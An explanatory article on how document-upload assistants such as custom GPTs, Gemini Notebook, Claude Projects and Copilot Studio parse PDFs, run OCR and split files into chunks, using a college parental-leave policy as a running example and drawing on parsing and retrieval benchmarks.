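# Assistants built on uploaded documents: how they search PDFs and where they fail

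## How assistants answer from uploaded files

An assistant built on uploaded documents is a chatbot that answers questions from files supplied by its builder. The builder uploads a set of files (the library), often as PDFs, such as a staff handbook, a term's readings or a company's travel policies. Other people then type questions in ordinary language and get written answers, sometimes with a link to the supporting passage. The main products in 2026 are OpenAI's custom GPTs, Google's Gemini Notebook (NotebookLM until July), Anthropic's Claude Projects and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Each runs on a large language model, a program that writes text after training on a very large body of writing. Much of the difficulty of relying on these assistants arises because the same model would also answer with no files attached.

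Suppose a college's library holds three documents about staff leave. The handbook is 120,000 tokens long, or roughly 90,000 words. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of a word in English. A table in the handbook lists 12 weeks of paid "family leave" after one to two years' service, and a footnote gives fixed-term staff only 6. A memo from 2019, which survives only as a scan, puts the figure at 8. An amendment from 2026 raises the 12 weeks to 16. A permanent employee asks, "How much parental leave do I get after 18 months?"

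The right answer is 16 weeks. To find it, the assistant has to connect "parental" with "family", pick the right row of the table, ignore the footnote because the employee is permanent, and follow the amendment over both older documents.

### Three places an answer can come from

One possible source is the model's training, which almost certainly did not include the college's internal documents. The model can still produce a fluent answer about parental leave from general knowledge, perhaps of US federal law, which entitles many employees to 12 weeks of unpaid family leave after a year in the job. That answer would match the number in the handbook's table, so someone who checked only the number would conclude that the assistant had read the handbook.

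The model can also answer from text in its context window, which is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can take in at once. The builder's instructions, the conversation so far, the question and any text from the library must all fit in it. OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gave the window as 128,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages, on 25 June 2026, and only part of that was available for uploaded text. The invented handbook alone would take up all but 8,000 tokens. A custom GPT starts every conversation fresh, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* of 1 November 2026, so the software has to supply the library's text again each time.

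To get around the size limit, the software searches the library for passages that seem relevant to the question and puts only those into the context window. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text-writing model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word passages.

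In one test, Lewis and colleagues asked the system to name the holders of 82 leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, once with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once with a 2018 copy. It got about 70 per cent right with the copy from the matching year and 12 per cent or less with the other, though the model was the same throughout. A college can therefore change its assistant's answers by uploading an amendment, but an out-of-date library will tend to produce out-of-date answers. Lewis and colleagues trained the search and writing components together. Products now generally attach a search tool to a finished model, and people use "RAG" for nearly any such arrangement.

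An assistant can also search beyond its uploaded files. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* of 27 August 2026 lists web search among the capabilities a builder can switch on. With web search on, the college's assistant could find another employer's leave policy and answer from that.

### From upload to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software parses each file, recovering its text, reading order, tables and headings. Many PDFs have a text layer, which stores their characters in machine-readable form. A plain scan such as the 2019 memo has no text layer, so the software needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the picture of the page into text. Next it cuts the text into chunks, the passages that a search will later return. For each chunk it computes an embedding, a list of numbers made so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists, and stores it in an index.

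Microsoft's *Unstructured data as a knowledge source* described much the same sequence for Copilot Studio on 2 February 2026. The system splits uploaded files into chunks, indexes the chunks as embeddings in Dataverse (Microsoft's store for business data), and answers each query from the chunks that match it best. When an organisation first turns the feature on, Dataverse may need 5 to 30 minutes to prepare before it processes any files, so a builder who tests the assistant straight after the first upload could be testing it on an empty index.

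When an employee asks a question, the software computes an embedding for it and looks for the chunks whose embeddings are closest, so a question about "parental leave" can turn up a table headed "family leave". Many systems also match keywords, a combination called hybrid search. The software then puts the best few chunks into the context window with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. When the library is small, a product may skip the search and load everything. In June, OpenAI described its Enterprise product as loading some of the text directly and leaving the rest to search.

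The last step is citation, which products handle differently. OpenAI advises builders of custom GPTs who want quotations or citations to ask for them in the instructions and specify the format. Google's assistant cites individual passages, but refers to the whole document when the source is very short, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions* as of 25 May 2026.

Each step can use only what the step before it delivered. If the search returns the handbook's table but misses the amendment, the model will answer "12 weeks" and cite a page where the number 12 does appear. The employee can't tell from the answer that a newer document exists.

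### Custom GPTs and the move to plugins

OpenAI launched custom GPTs in November 2023. They are versions of ChatGPT that a builder sets up for one purpose, without writing code, by combining instructions, uploaded files and selected tools. OpenAI calls the uploaded files "knowledge" and recommends using them for reference material such as handbooks and guides. It tells builders to put rules and tone in the instructions, because those apply to every conversation. If the college uploads a page of rules that includes "always check for amendments", the rule may have no effect unless a search retrieves that page.

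OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* (27 November 2026) says that a GPT can hold 20 knowledge files of up to 512 MB each, and that no text document can exceed 2 million tokens. It also cautions that the GPT may not read pictures inside those files.

In early December 2026, OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* gave 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability on 26 October. Existing GPTs keep working until their retirement date, but a GPT becomes read-only once its creator has migrated it.

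Published dates conflict for workspaces that have been granted more time. THE Journal's trade report *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (5 October 2026) gave 11 February 2027 for Enterprise customers with an approved deferral. On 1 November, OpenAI gave the same date for those customers and for FedRAMP workspaces, which operate under the US government's security programme for cloud services. By early December, OpenAI had moved the date for both groups to 28 February 2027. The newest date is the one to plan by, unless a workspace's own notice gives a different one.

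Plugins are the replacement for GPTs. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* described a plugin as a package that can contain skills (reusable instructions for a task), connections to outside services, or both. THE Journal reported that when a GPT is migrated, its instructions become a skill and its knowledge files become reference files in the plugin. OpenAI tells creators only that they "may be able to migrate" published instructions and knowledge, depending on the account or workspace.

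Conversations, the choice of model and the sharing settings do not carry over to the new plugin, and a creator may have to rebuild custom links to other services. Only the latest published version moves, according to the consumer guide *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems* (Komando, 1 December 2026). If the invented college had added its 2026 amendment to a draft but never published that draft, the plugin would again answer 12 weeks.

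Users have less control over the change than creators do. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* of 17 September 2026, a public GPT follows the timetable of the workspace where its creator built it, regardless of the user's plan, and access to the GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. The plugin starts out private, so a college that migrates its leave assistant must also share it again.

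Komando suggests that creators who see no migration button use a ChatGPT project, a workspace with its own instructions and files. The creator pastes in the GPT's old instructions and uploads its files by hand. This may not work on a free account, because a free project holds 5 files and a GPT may have had 20.

At the same time, Google is replacing a comparable product, Gems (customised versions of its Gemini chatbot), with Skills. Komando reports that the automatic conversion leaves out zip files and old Office formats such as .doc. Skills also have a 100 MB cap on files, and Google drops the largest ones first to fit, which in a library like the college's may well include the handbook.

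### Gemini Notebook, Claude Projects and Copilot Studio

Google renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, presented it as the same standalone product with deeper ties to Google's other services. Users put sources into a notebook and ask questions about all of them or a selection. In May, before the name change, Google explained that when a notebook contains many sources, the software retrieves the most relevant information and builds the response from it. Google advises users who get no answer to ask a more precise question, since this helps the software find the right material. The advice is reasonable, but the employee in the example cannot easily follow it without knowing that the handbook's term is "family leave".

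When the files in a Claude Project approach the limit of the context window, Claude switches to retrieval, which expands the project's capacity by up to ten times, according to Anthropic's *What are projects?* of 26 November 2026. Only paid plans have this feature. Anthropic also says that response quality holds up after the switch, but this is a vendor's assurance, not a measurement. Adding one more file may push a project over the threshold, and from then on the answer to a question about the handbook depends on what the search returns, even if the handbook hasn't changed. Anthropic has also begun moving some users' projects to a new version, still in beta, and says that files and instructions move with them.

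Organisations use Copilot Studio to build assistants, or "agents", for their staff or customers. An agent's knowledge can include uploaded files, folders from Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint storage services, websites, and articles from other business systems. As of February, Microsoft allowed only five different sources at a time. If a folder contains more files than the maximum, the software indexes files up to that limit and ignores the rest, without showing which ones it left out. A file that is password-protected or labelled "Confidential" can also be left out of answers even though it still appears in the agent's list of knowledge.

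The limits that the companies state are as follows.

| Product | Stated limit for one library | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT | 20 files, each up to 512 MB and, for text documents, 2 million tokens | 27 November 2026 (OpenAI) |
| ChatGPT project | 5 files on the free plan, 25 on Go and Plus, 40 on Edu, Pro, Business and Enterprise; same size limits | 27 November 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Gemini Notebook | 50 sources without a paid upgrade, each up to 500,000 words or 200 MB | 25 May 2026 (Google) |
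| Claude Project | about one context window, or up to ten times as much on paid plans | 26 November 2026 (Anthropic) |
| Copilot Studio agent | 500 knowledge objects, such as files, folders or websites | 2 February 2026 (Microsoft) |

Most of these figures are far larger than what a model processes for a single question. Twenty text documents at OpenAI's maximum come to 40 million tokens, more than 300 times the context window OpenAI gave for ChatGPT Enterprise in June. Even a window ten times that size would hold only about a thirtieth of them. So a successful upload mainly shows that a file was small enough and of an accepted type. The college's scanned memo would meet every size limit in the table even if the software couldn't recover any of its text.

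## What software can read in a PDF

Anyone who opens the college's scanned memo from 2019 can read that parental leave is 8 weeks. A program that relies on a text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in a file, can't read this because the memo doesn't have one.

The visible page is what appears when a viewer, such as a web browser, draws the file. In a PDF exported from a word processor, it largely matches the text layer because the viewer draws the page from the same characters. The two differ when a chart is a picture, because its numbers are visible but missing from the text layer. A scanner's software can also place invisible, misread text behind a legible page. An assistant that works from extracted text can use only what the extraction recovered, however clear the page looks.

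### Characters without paragraphs

Adobe released the PDF format in 1993 so that a document would look the same on any screen or printer. Each page is a list of instructions to set a font and size, draw characters at a given position, or draw a line between two points. These instructions don't have to mark where a paragraph ends or which numbers belong to the same row. The format allows tags for headings, paragraphs and table cells, mainly to help screen readers for blind people, but many files lack them and some parsers ignore them.

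A parser therefore has to work out the structure from the positions. It may even have to guess where the spaces between words are, since some programs leave a gap on the page without storing a space character. The order of the instructions may not match the reading order either, because a program can draw the parts of a page in any sequence.

Parsers often scramble text set in columns. Suppose a page of the handbook has leave rules on the left and parking rules on the right. A parser that reads straight across produces something like "Employees may take Permits cost $40 paid leave after per term". All the words are there, but a search for either rule returns the two mixed together. Running headers cause less trouble, although one can land in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page. Some parsers delete headers for that reason. If the college's amendment gives its effective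 date only in the header, deleting the header also removes the evidence that the amendment is newer than the handbook.

Footnotes cause two problems. The number 12 followed by a small raised "1" can come out as "121", which turns 12 weeks of leave into 121. The note itself usually ends up at the bottom of the extracted page, after whatever text stood between it and the table. A fixed-term employee who should get 6 weeks might then be told 12, because nothing in the extracted text connects the exception to the number.

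The worst trouble is in the table. Say that it has three rows, for service of under one year, one to two years, and over two years. The first group gets no family leave and its cell is blank, the second gets 12 weeks and the third gets 20. A parser that reads down the columns produces the three lengths of service followed by "12, 20", because a blank cell stores nothing. Matched in order, 12 weeks now belongs to people with under a year's service and 20 weeks to the employee with 18 months. Both numbers do appear in the handbook, so a quick check against the page could miss the error. (Even a correctly extracted table can be cut apart later, when the software divides the document into chunks.)

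Parsers can also lose formatting. In many PDFs a strikethrough is a line drawn across the characters, so a parser that collects only characters returns the deleted words along with the current ones.

### Text PDFs, bare scans and bad OCR

It helps builders to sort PDFs by what their text layers contain. A text PDF, such as a handbook exported from Word, takes its characters directly from the original document, so its letters and digits are usually right. Most of its problems are with order and structure, but a faulty font table can make the extracted text gibberish even though the page displays normally.

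Software can't read a scan without embedded text, like the memo, unless some program runs OCR on it. This does no harm for the employee's question, because the memo is out of date. But if the 2026 amendment were the scan, the assistant would answer "12 weeks" from the handbook. Offices often print a document, sign it and scan it back in, so the newest and most authoritative file in a library may well be unreadable.

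A scan with poor OCR text is harder to notice than one with no text. Many office scanners add a text layer automatically, so the file passes the usual test of dragging the cursor over a line to see whether it highlights. In that layer, "8 weeks" may have become "3 weeks" and "parental leave" may have become "parenta1 1eave", which an exact keyword search would miss. A parser may also use this old text layer instead of running the better OCR now available. Copying a passage into a plain text editor and comparing the figures with the page can reveal these errors.

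### What ChatGPT and Copilot read

How much of a PDF ChatGPT reads depends on how the user uploads it and which plan they have. According to OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* in June 2026, PDFs uploaded as GPT knowledge or project files got "text-only retrieval". ChatGPT also read pictures and diagrams in PDFs attached to a prompt, but only on the Enterprise plan. On all other plans, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* stated that month, ChatGPT would extract the digital text "and discard any images".

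OpenAI seems to have dropped the Enterprise restriction. By 3 December, it described ChatGPT as able to analyse both text and images in PDFs attached to a chat, and no longer limited this to one plan. It still distinguishes between attached and stored files, but in softer wording. GPT knowledge and project files are "handled differently from direct chat attachments", and images embedded in them "may not be included automatically". For questions about a particular chart, OpenAI advises attaching the PDF to the conversation or uploading the image separately.

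A builder who tests the scanned memo by attaching it to a chat can therefore be misled. A correct answer shows that ChatGPT can read the memo as an attachment, but the GPT may still get no text from the same memo stored as knowledge. An employee who has a copy can attach it to a chat with the GPT, where visual reading also works, but most employees ask the assistant because they don't have the document to hand.

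Plugins may change this again. OpenAI calls a plugin's stored files "reference files", but that name alone doesn't establish whether the software will read the images in them. A creator who migrates a GPT should ask the new plugin about a fact that appears only in an image, even if the old GPT passed the same test.

Organisations that build their own software have more control. OpenAI's interface for developers can send both a PDF's text and images of its pages to models that accept images, and developers can set how much visual detail to include. Two assistants running on the same model can therefore differ in whether they can read a scan.

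Microsoft's products have shown a similar split. In *Copilot agent can't read PDF files*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a user (Intranet AI, 2025) described building an agent for a client from a SharePoint folder of scanned PDFs. The ordinary Copilot Chat could answer questions about the files' contents, but the agent only guessed from their titles. A Microsoft moderator inferred from the list of supported file types that the agent-building tool was "highly likely" to process only text-based PDFs correctly. The moderator suggested running OCR first or converting the files to .txt, .docx or .html. This one case from June 2025 is weak evidence about Copilot Studio today, but the symptom matters because an assistant that guesses from a title like "Parental leave 2019" can sound as if it has read the document.

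The quickest way to find out whether Gemini Notebook or a Claude Project can read scanned pages is to upload one by itself, containing a fact no model could guess, and ask for that fact.

### When the characters are right and the answer is wrong

OCR developers usually report how closely the output matches a correct transcription, character by character. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good score leads to good answers. Its benchmark, InduOCRBench, contains 570 documents with 3,402 pages, selected from 10,000 in real business use to cover 11 difficult types, including watermarked pages, handwriting, tables that run across pages and very long receipts.

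The study ran ten OCR systems on these documents and put every output through the same steps. The software split the text into chunks of at most 256 tokens, retrieved 100 candidate chunks, scored them again more carefully (reranking) to keep the best ten, and had GPT-5 write an answer. Another model graded the answers. Since only the OCR changed, differences in the answers can be traced to it.

Their best example is a contract with a delivery deadline of 60 days and a late penalty of $2,000 a day. The earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000, were still on the page but struck out. OCR read every character correctly but lost the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model could not tell which terms were in force and attributed the confusion to "drafting errors". The college could easily run into this problem. If its amendment shows the change as a struck-out 12 followed by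 a 16, the extracted text will include both numbers without showing that the 12 was deleted.

The results for nine of the types show how loosely the two measures are connected. The OCR figures are averages over the ten systems.

| Type of document | OCR accuracy (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Meaning carried by formatting | 82.9 | about 53 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
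| Very high resolution | 78.8 | 85.2 |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Very long pages | 23.6 | 42.6 |

Watermarked pages had slightly worse OCR than pages with meaningful formatting, yet led to far better answers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When the text is in the right order and only some characters are wrong, the model can work out the damaged words from their surroundings. That is plausible for words, but a leave policy also depends on numbers. The model can use context to correct "parenta1" to "parental", but not to tell whether a 3 was originally an 8.

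The 53 per cent figure applies to questions whose answer depends on formatting, such as which of two deadlines is still valid. GPT-5 generated the questions for most document types, but people wrote the formatting questions by hand and made them depend on things like underlining, bold text and red annotations. The figure therefore does not mean that assistants get half of all questions wrong on documents with some bold text.

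With text from one OCR system, PaddleOCR-VL, the share of needed evidence that the search found on the formatting questions was about 11 points lower than with a perfect transcription, while answer accuracy was 41 points lower. In many cases the search evidently found the right passage, but the text lacked the formatting needed to answer the question. On very wide pages, both measures fell by about 20 points. Better searching might help when a page's text is out of order, but it can't recover formatting, such as a strikethrough, that the OCR left out.

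The study gives two conflicting figures for how accurate the answers would be with perfect text. In the main comparison, answers based on hand-corrected transcriptions are 100 per cent accurate for every type of document. In a later analysis, their average accuracy is 89.76 per cent, against 73.54 per cent with PaddleOCR-VL's text. Sun and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures, but the lower one seems safer to use because it fits the average loss of 16.22 points they report elsewhere. If it is right, about one answer in ten would fail even with flawless parsing, and parsing errors add about 16 percentage points to the failure rate on this deliberately difficult collection. Parsing errors should reduce accuracy less in a library of ordinary exported handbooks.

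### Wrong numbers on clean pages

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows that software makes serious errors even in reading clean images. The study introduced PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 generated pages, each in three versions: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and a real capture such as a phone photograph of a printout. The content is the same in all three, so any drop in score between versions comes from the image.

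On a clean page, a specialised model called GLM-OCR changed the total on a bill of lading (a shipping document) from USD 426,370 to USD 420,370. The amount in words on the same page stayed correct, but only someone who compared the two would notice the error. On another clean page, a museum's starting conversion rate of 26 per cent came out as 20.

Some errors put a correct number in the wrong place. On a warped image of a quotation, one model gave 20 per cent as the share of the payment for hardware delivery. The correct share was 40 per cent, and the 20 per cent was for project acceptance. The parser was working, but it made the same kind of error as the shifted row in the college's leave table.

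Across 58 models, the average score was 3.3 points lower on digitally degraded pages than on clean ones, and 11.6 points lower on real captures. Part of the larger drop came from 83 of the 1,475 real captures, which human reviewers judged too poor to verify. Excluding them raised scores by an average of 2.3 points among the 51 models rechecked. The best average over all three versions was 79.7 out of 100. The score combines text, formulas and tables, so it does not mean that a fifth of the words are wrong, and it is not a forecast of how well a model would read a college handbook with few formulas.

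The usual scores also barely reflect the errors that matter most. On a page with 3,000 characters, one wrong digit changes a character-level score by a fraction of a per cent, even if the digit is part of somebody's leave entitlement. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by ranking errors by how badly each could mislead a reader and adjusting its scoring to follow that order. A critical error, such as a changed amount or a lost "not", must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100 however long the page is, while a harmless difference, such as writing 1,250 as 1250, must not lower it at all.

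On one of the researchers' pages, a parser invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave both this output and a faithful copy of the page 98.6. The new measure gave the output with the invented table 58.7 and the faithful copy 100. The researchers acknowledge that the severity levels are their own judgements, and a college might weigh the errors differently.

Researchers at LlamaIndex scored 44 set-ups on 4,317 pages in November 2026. The best dedicated parser, LlamaParse, got 90.1, and the best general model reading page images directly, Claude Opus 5.5, got 85.7. LlamaIndex sells LlamaParse, so the parser's first place deserves some caution. Most of its lead came from charts, where it scored 92.6 against 74.1, but charts matter little for a staff handbook. Opus 5.5 scored higher on text, 92.7 against 90.3, and the two were within a point of each other on tables. As a group, the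 leading general models had higher median scores than the dedicated parsers on both text and tables. A general model also ranked first overall on PureDocBench, which tests neither charts nor forms.

*ParseBench-2* includes pages that test whether a parser preserves strikethrough that changes meaning and leaves blank form fields blank. LlamaParse scored 93.6 on formatting and Opus 5.5 scored 89.4, so current tools can avoid the loss in Sun and colleagues' contract. Whether an assistant avoids it depends on which parser its maker chose, and the person uploading the file usually has no say in that.

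Good parsing is also cheap. At the prices Doulcet and colleagues recorded, parsing a 200-page handbook would cost about $5.60 with the top LlamaParse setting and $13 with Opus 5.5. A cheaper LlamaParse setting, which scored 84.6 overall, would cost about 80 cents.

### Tables in a complete system

Parsing benchmarks check only the extracted text. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested the final answers, using 93 questions about eight research papers on AI. Its first, basic system extracted plain text, ignored tables and figures, and passed the three best chunks to a model. With the best of six open models, the system scored 0.63 out of 1 on questions about the text, but it never scored above 0.23 on questions about tables. Depending on the model, it also presented wrong or incomplete answers as fact on 38 to 85 per cent of the table questions, instead of responding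 that it had no answer.

Hildebrand and colleagues then tried a second system with OCR and a tool that recovers table structure. The best score on text questions rose to 0.78, but the best score on tables stayed at 0.23. Instead of searching for passages, this system put each relevant document into the prompt and cut it off at 15,000 characters, which is only the first few pages of a typical research paper. Many of the tables may have been recovered correctly and then cut, so the low score may not mean that OCR doesn't help with tables.

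Four commercial models from 2024 and 2025 that accept images as well as text scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same table questions. The gap is large, but these models were stronger in general, and the researchers could not see how the makers' software handled the files. The sample is also small. The scores are consistent with about 13 table questions, in which case 0.23 means three right answers. The result does support the modest conclusion that a system which discards tables will often answer questions about them anyway.

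### Searching pictures of pages

Because converting a page to text loses so much, some systems search images of the pages instead. ColPali, a retrieval model from 2024, divides each page image into small patches and computes an embedding for every patch. It also computes an embedding for each token of the question. To score a page, it finds the patch that best matches each token and adds up the scores of those matches. The highest-scoring pages go to a model that can read images. Successors such as ColQwen2 keep the same design but use a different vision model.

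This would make the college's scanned memo searchable without OCR. The leave table would also keep its rows, because the model would process the page as an image with its layout intact. But the index is much larger, with around a thousand embeddings for a page where a text index might need one or two. A model also still has to read the number from the image, so the risk of a wrong digit moves to a later step.

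In June, OpenAI described a method for ChatGPT Enterprise that indexed the images in an attached PDF together with their associated text, so a search that found a paragraph could also retrieve the diagram beside it. ChatGPT ignored images in other documents, such as Word files, and OpenAI advised converting those to PDF before attaching them.

Page images can be a worse input than OCR text. In one version of Sun and colleagues' test, the search still used OCR text, but GPT-5 answered from images of the retrieved pages. Average accuracy fell from 73.5 to 52.9 per cent, but it rose from 40.3 to 51.6 per cent on the formatting questions, as one would expect if GPT-5 could now see strikethroughs and colours. The size of the drop may not carry over to ColPali-style search, which this test did not use, or to the models of late 2026, which are well ahead of GPT-5. Still, the results favour giving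 a model both the text and the page image, as OpenAI's developer interface can.

### Preparing files before upload

Most of these failures are easier to prevent than to detect. The best first step is to look for the original file. If the handbook exists as a Word document, a PDF exported from it will have a cleaner text layer than any OCR tool can produce from a scan of the printed copy.

If only a scan exists, the builder can run OCR on it and proofread the result. Proofreading 200 pages is impractical, but checking the numbers, dates and names in a one-page memo takes a minute. A fresh scan of the paper copy is better than a phone photograph, since every kind of parser in PureDocBench scored much lower on real captures. If the file already has a text layer from an old scanner, replacing that layer is safer than trusting it.

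Copying the most important pages of a text PDF into a plain text editor takes a few minutes and reveals problems such as columns that run together, tables that collapse into lists, and a 12 with footnote 1 that turns into "121". The check is rough, because the assistant's parser may do better or worse than the copy command, but a table that comes out scrambled is worth rewriting.

The most reliable fix for a table that people will ask about is to rewrite it as sentences. The college could add a short text file with this wording: "Permanent employees with one to two years' service get 16 weeks of paid family leave, also called parental leave. This replaces the 12 weeks in the staff handbook." The conditions are in the text itself, so understanding it doesn't depend on rows or columns, and including the second name for the leave helps the search. Another sentence could cover the exception for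 fixed-term staff, which is now in a footnote. Someone would have to maintain the new file and check it against the official document whenever the policy changes.

Before uploading an amendment, the builder should accept the tracked changes, delete the struck-out words and state in plain text what replaces what. Important dates belong in the body of the document, not in a header or footer. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to remove headers and footers as noise unless they held something of substance, and not every parser will keep those exceptions. A chart or diagram in a GPT's knowledge files needs a written description beside it, at least for the facts people are likely to ask about.

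Converting a Word document to PDF can help if an employee will attach it to a chat and ask about its pictures. For a stored library that works from text, a .docx or .txt file may be better because it keeps its paragraphs, which leaves the parser less to infer.

After uploading, the builder can ask the assistant to quote the exact text behind an answer. OpenAI's sample instructions for document questions also include this request. A quotation reading "12 16 weeks" shows that a strikethrough was lost. The builder should compare even a clean quotation with the page, because the model may have tidied up a garbled passage while copying it.

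## Dividing documents into passages

The software next cuts the handbook into chunks, the passages that a search returns. Even if it has read the college's leave table correctly, it can put the table and its footnote in different chunks, and the model may then receive the table without the footnote.

A page of the handbook holds about 600 tokens, but a chunk can start halfway down one page and end halfway down the next. It can contain half a paragraph or six paragraphs. A chunk is not necessarily a self-contained statement, meaning one that makes sense on its own, such as "Permanent employees with one to two years' service get 16 weeks of paid family leave." Some research systems break sentences into small self-contained statements and index those. *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this approach.

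### Fixed-size cutting with overlap

The simplest method is to count tokens. The software takes the first 800 tokens as one chunk, moves forward by fewer than 800, takes another 800, and continues to the end. The text that neighbouring chunks share, called the overlap, is meant to ensure that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a reference page for developers, listed a default chunk size of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. Developers could set any chunk size from 100 to 4,096 tokens and an overlap of up to half the chunk, so the default overlap was the maximum for that size. OpenAI has not published whether custom GPTs use the same values, so a GPT may well divide the handbook differently from the examples here.

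With these defaults, a new chunk starts every 400 tokens. The last one starts 800 tokens before the end of the 120,000-token handbook, so there are (120,000 − 800) ÷ 400 + 1 = 299 chunks. Without overlap there would be 150. Overlap roughly doubles the index because it puts nearly every token in two chunks.

When 800-token chunks start every 400 tokens, any passage of up to about 400 tokens, or 300 words, appears whole in at least one chunk. The passage begins at most 399 tokens after the nearest preceding chunk start, which leaves at least 401 tokens of that chunk for it. A 600-token passage fits in a single chunk only about half the time, depending on where it starts, and a passage of more than 800 tokens never does. If a handbook has a long salary table, a row 900 tokens below the column headings can't be in the same chunk as them. The model may then receive "Grade 7: 41,200, 43,900, 46,100"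 without the headings that explain the three amounts.

Tests of smaller overlaps have found little benefit. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) asked a model short factual questions about Wikipedia and gave it the same amount of retrieved text each time. Overlaps of up to 20 per cent changed the share of exactly correct answers by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a 20 per cent overlap produced 1.25 times as many chunks as no overlap.

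*Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) found that overlap made retrieval worse. In English articles, overlaps of about 10 and 20 per cent lowered the share of needed evidence retrieved by 3.0 and 3.9 points, although only the second difference was clearly more than chance. Duplicated text probably used up part of a fixed limit on retrieved text. With OpenAI's defaults, 400 of the 1,600 tokens in two neighbouring chunks are repeats. Neither study tested an overlap of half a chunk, as in those defaults. The results may also not apply to documents where an answer depends on a footnote further down the page, since short factual answers on Wikipedia seldom do.

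### What a cut can separate

Suppose the handbook's row for one to two years' service begins at token 60,350, and the footnote giving fixed-term staff only 6 weeks' leave begins at token 60,850. One chunk runs from token 60,001 to 60,800 and contains the row. The next runs from 60,401 to 61,200 and contains the footnote. Although the chunks overlap, none contains both. If a fixed-term employee asks about leave and the search returns only the first of these chunks, the text passed to the model won't include the exception.

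The position of the cuts is partly a matter of luck. If someone adds a 100-token paragraph to the handbook's introduction, the row moves to token 60,450 and the footnote to 60,950, so the chunk that starts at 60,401 now contains both. An edit on the first page can therefore improve or worsen an answer about leave, even if the leave table is unchanged. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, a typical revision of an English article forced the software to redo 57 per cent of its embedding work when it cut by counting tokens, compared with 38 per cent when it cut at paragraph breaks first.

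Cuts also separate words from what they refer to. Two pages into the section on family leave, the handbook might say, "The college continues to pay pension contributions during this period." The chunk containing that sentence may not include the words "family leave" or "parental leave", so a search for pension contributions on parental leave may miss it. If the search does return it, the model has to guess which period the sentence means, and the handbook could have similar rules for sabbaticals or probation.

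In *CRAwLeR*, a thesis on searching legal texts, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) collected real cases of this kind from Danish and Polish law. One Polish provision gives the dates for paying "the specific purpose grant referred to in paragraph 1". Only paragraph 1 shows that the grant is for textbooks at art schools, so a question about textbook money shares almost no words with the passage that answers it.

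Researchers disagree about how much information is lost when documents are cut into chunks. Singh (2026) tested this in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with 800 questions about four sets of Indian government rules, including the civil service leave rules with their tables of entitlements. With every combination of parser and cutting method, over 98 per cent of the text needed for the answers survived in some chunk. Singh therefore attributes most failures to the search, which ranked the right chunk too low. But each piece of needed text came from a single paragraph or table row, and Singh counted it as present if 80 per cent of its tokens were in a chunk, so a row of leave entitlements separated from its footnote would still count as present.

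*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On several collections, the search found the right document about 95 per cent of the time or more at every chunk size tested, and the paper attributes the remaining differences in performance mainly to information lost in chunking. That doesn't follow, because a search can find the right document and still return the wrong part of it. If a college has three documents about leave, finding the handbook is easier than finding the right passage in it.

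### Cutting at headings or changes of topic

Splitting by token count ignores how a document is organised. The software can instead split at headings, making each section a chunk and dividing any section that is too long. It may also copy the heading onto every piece. The pension sentence would then carry the label "Family leave", if the parser recognised the heading.

Singh compared this method with plain 256-token chunks. With the simplest parser and the E5-base embedding model, the first five results contained 90.4 per cent of the needed evidence with section chunks and 87.2 per cent with plain chunks. The gap was smaller over the first ten results, at 94.9 and 93.7 per cent. Each section chunk also carried the name of its document and section, so some of the gain may come from that label rather than from where the text was cut. The results also depended on the parser, and each part's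 separate results didn't predict the best combination.

Splitting documents by structure can make an index much smaller. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), it produced 911 chunks from a company's files, while fixed-size splitting produced 4,014. The average search took 431 milliseconds instead of 510, a difference a user wouldn't notice.

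Another method, semantic chunking, splits a document where the meaning shifts. The software computes an embedding for each sentence, measures the distance between neighbouring embeddings, and cuts wherever that distance exceeds a threshold. The method has done poorly in controlled tests, although it seems well suited to a handbook that moves from leave to parking.

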